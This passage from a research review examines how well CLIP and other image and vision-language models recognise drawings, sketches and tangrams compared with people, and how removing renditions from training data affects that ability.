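In a second study, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They removed renditions from the training set, whether or not these resembled a test image. They labelled 19,000 web images by hand, counting an image as natural if it kept fine texture and as a rendition if its textures were flat or simplified. They used most of these labels to train programs that sorted the remaining images. They kept only the images that the programs classified with high confidence, which left 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions. They also removed images of the wrong kind from the test sets.

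They then trained CLIP networks, again ViT-B/32 transformers, on sets of 57 million images. The table gives average accuracy on five test sets of natural images and seven of renditions.

| Training images | Natural images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million natural images replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

CLIP trained without renditions, such as drawings and cartoons, was less than half as accurate on renditions as CLIP trained on random web images, although it was slightly more accurate on natural images. The relative loss in accuracy on renditions was similar for training sets from 4 million to 57 million images, so more photographs alone are unlikely to close the gap.

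Renditions are enough to restore the lost accuracy. The network trained on only natural images and renditions (second row) did as well on renditions as the one trained on random images, even though its training set had no ambiguous images, such as collages and photographs with large stylised elements. Ambiguous images make up at least a quarter of the random web images and are also missing from the set without renditions, so their absence could have contributed to the loss.

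The two studies seem to disagree because they removed different images. The 2024 study found that renditions still made up at least 6.4% of the 187 million images in the most heavily reduced training set from 2023. If a test image was a sketch of a dog, the 2023 method removed very similar sketches of dogs but left sketches of cats and horses. A network could learn from those how lines represent an animal's edges, and combine this with what it had learned about dogs from photographs. The researchers raised this possibility in 2023.

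So CLIP needs to have seen many drawings, but none has to be much like the one in the test. It does generalise from some drawings to others. Generalising to drawings from photographs alone is harder, and CLIP does this much less well than its usual scores suggest.

Photographs still help networks learn to recognize drawings. When Mayilvahanan and colleagues added renditions to sets of natural images in the 2024 study, networks trained on more natural images needed far fewer renditions to recognize them with the same accuracy. This fits the experiments in which researchers retrained only part of a network on drawings. Training on photographs seems to produce features that are useful for drawings, but the network needs some drawings to learn how to use them.

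The CLIP networks in both studies were transformers. In the 2024 study, Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect the same result for convolutional versions because Fang and colleagues found that architecture has little effect on robustness. Training a convolutional CLIP on the same 57 million natural images would be more convincing.

### Sketches made in four seconds

Measuring how a network's accuracy changes as drawings become simpler requires drawings with different amounts of detail. Mukherjee, Huey and colleagues (2023) varied the detail in *SEVA* by giving 5,563 people at most 4, 8, 16 or 32 seconds to draw objects from 128 categories, such as lions and banjos. They collected about 90,000 sketches, and in another experiment 1,709 people labeled 8,192 of them.

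The researchers compared 17 networks, nine of them convolutional, with people. For each network, they trained a linear probe on the last convolutional or attention block's activations for sketches, so the results don't show how the networks themselves would have labelled the sketches.

Besides accuracy, they measured how uncertain the answers were, using entropy:

H = −Σ p_i × log(p_i)

Here p_i is the share of answers that give label i. If everyone answers "lion", H is 0, and H rises as the answers spread over more labels. A third score, from 0 to 1, is higher when the wrong answers are closely related to the correct one, such as "tiger" for a lion. The table shows people's results.

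| Drawing time | Correct answers | Entropy | Relatedness of other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds | 3.1% | 1.96 | 0.63 |
| 8 seconds | 8.2% | 1.81 | 0.70 |
| 16 seconds | 13.9% | 1.69 | 0.75 |
| 32 seconds | 19.9% | 1.56 | 0.79 |

People may have recognised more than a fifth of the most detailed sketches, because their accuracy was calculated from all their guesses. They chose from 1,854 labels and could give up to five for each sketch, so someone who suggested "cat", "tiger" and "lion" for a lion had one correct answer out of three. The probes were trained on sketches of the 128 categories and chose only among those. Because of this difference, Mukherjee and colleagues tested whether the same kinds of sketch, such as lions drawn in eight seconds, were difficult for both people and networks, rather than comparing their accuracy directly.

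To some extent they were. The networks' answers also became more accurate and less varied as the sketches became more detailed, and their mistakes became more closely related to the right answer. CLIP was among the most accurate networks and among those whose results most resembled people's. But on all three measures, groups of people agreed with each other far more than any network agreed with people. The networks also did not differ reliably in how well the relatedness of their mistakes matched people's, so CLIP's mistakes were not detectably closer to human ones than the other networks' were, despite its broader training.

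An earlier version of the 12-network study, *Evaluating machine comprehension of sketch meaning at different levels of abstraction* (Mukherjee, Huey and colleagues, 2023), helps separate the effect of training from that of architecture because it included two ResNet-50s. One was trained only on ImageNet, and the other was also trained on a far larger collection of images. The second matched the pattern of people's accuracy more closely.

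The researchers also tested drawings by CLIPasso, a program that adjusts a fixed number of pen strokes until CLIP's activations for the drawing are close to its activations for a photograph. People recognised these drawings about as well as human sketches. This is good evidence that CLIP's activations capture much of what makes a drawing recognisable, at least after training that included drawings. With few strokes, however, the labels viewers suggested for CLIPasso's drawings differed more from those they suggested for human sketches of the same object, so the program seems to simplify objects differently from people.

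### Vision-language models and parts of a sketch

Recent tests mostly use vision-language models, which connect an image network to a language model and can answer questions about a picture. Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *SEA*, tested whether such models can identify the parts of a sketch. Twelve volunteers drew 23,100 sketches in 300 classes, and annotators recorded which typical parts each sketch contained, such as the stripes or ears of a zebra. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, was 85.5% accurate at judging whether a part was present, and the open models ranged from 52.6% to 81.2%.

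The published error rates imply that about 65% of the parts were present, so a model that always answered "present" would score about 65%. By that baseline, GPT-4o and the best open models did recognise many parts, while two of the open models scored below it. GPT-4o also had an advantage, because the researchers replaced any sketch for which GPT-4o's caption didn't name the right class.

*Perception of Ambiguous Tangram Shapes by Vision-Language Models* (de Graaf, 2026), a small bachelor's thesis, compared three open models with people on 20 tangrams, which are figures assembled from seven geometric pieces. The models agreed with people more often on figures that looked like a person than on more abstract ones, and rotating the figures often changed the models' answers. A tangram has no correct label, so the study measured agreement with people instead of accuracy.

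The open models in both studies use vision transformers, and OpenAI has not published the design of GPT-4o's image network. The results therefore show how well current systems interpret simple drawings, but they aren't evidence about convolutional networks. Li and Jiao's networks, by contrast, were convolutional.

### A fair comparison with people

Removing drawings from CLIP's training data may seem unfair, since most adults have seen thousands of drawings. The participants in SEVA were English speakers in the United States, so they had probably seen picture books, cartoons and road signs since childhood. Comparing them with a network trained only on photographs doesn't separate ability from experience with drawings.

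A matched comparison would need people and networks with similar experience of pictures. People with ordinary experience should be compared with a network whose training included drawings. SEVA's CLIP comes close, and its pattern of answers still differed from people's. A network trained without drawings should be compared with people who have seen almost none, like the boy Hochberg and Brooks described. He could name familiar objects in line drawings, while a CLIP trained without renditions averaged only 17.8% on its rendition tests. This suggests that people go from real objects to drawings more easily than networks do, but the comparison involves only one child, and he and the network saw different pictures.

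People and networks would also have to take the same test, with the same drawings, the same choice of labels and no practice with sketches beforehand. In SEVA, the probes were trained on sketches and had a shorter list of labels, which makes the networks look better. In tests with ImageNet's 1,000 classes, networks must often distinguish breeds of dog, while people may only have to say "dog", which makes the networks look worse.

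The objects should also be equally familiar to the child and the network, which is harder to arrange. A child sees the same things move and turn every day, whereas a network trained on web photographs sees millions of separate images, many showing things the child has never encountered. Training convolutional networks and transformers on video recorded from a child's point of view, with all pictures removed, would bring their experience closer to the child's. If both kinds of network recognised simple drawings of familiar objects, the current failures would be mostly due to the kind of photographs used for training. If only the transformers recognised them, convolution would be a more likely cause.
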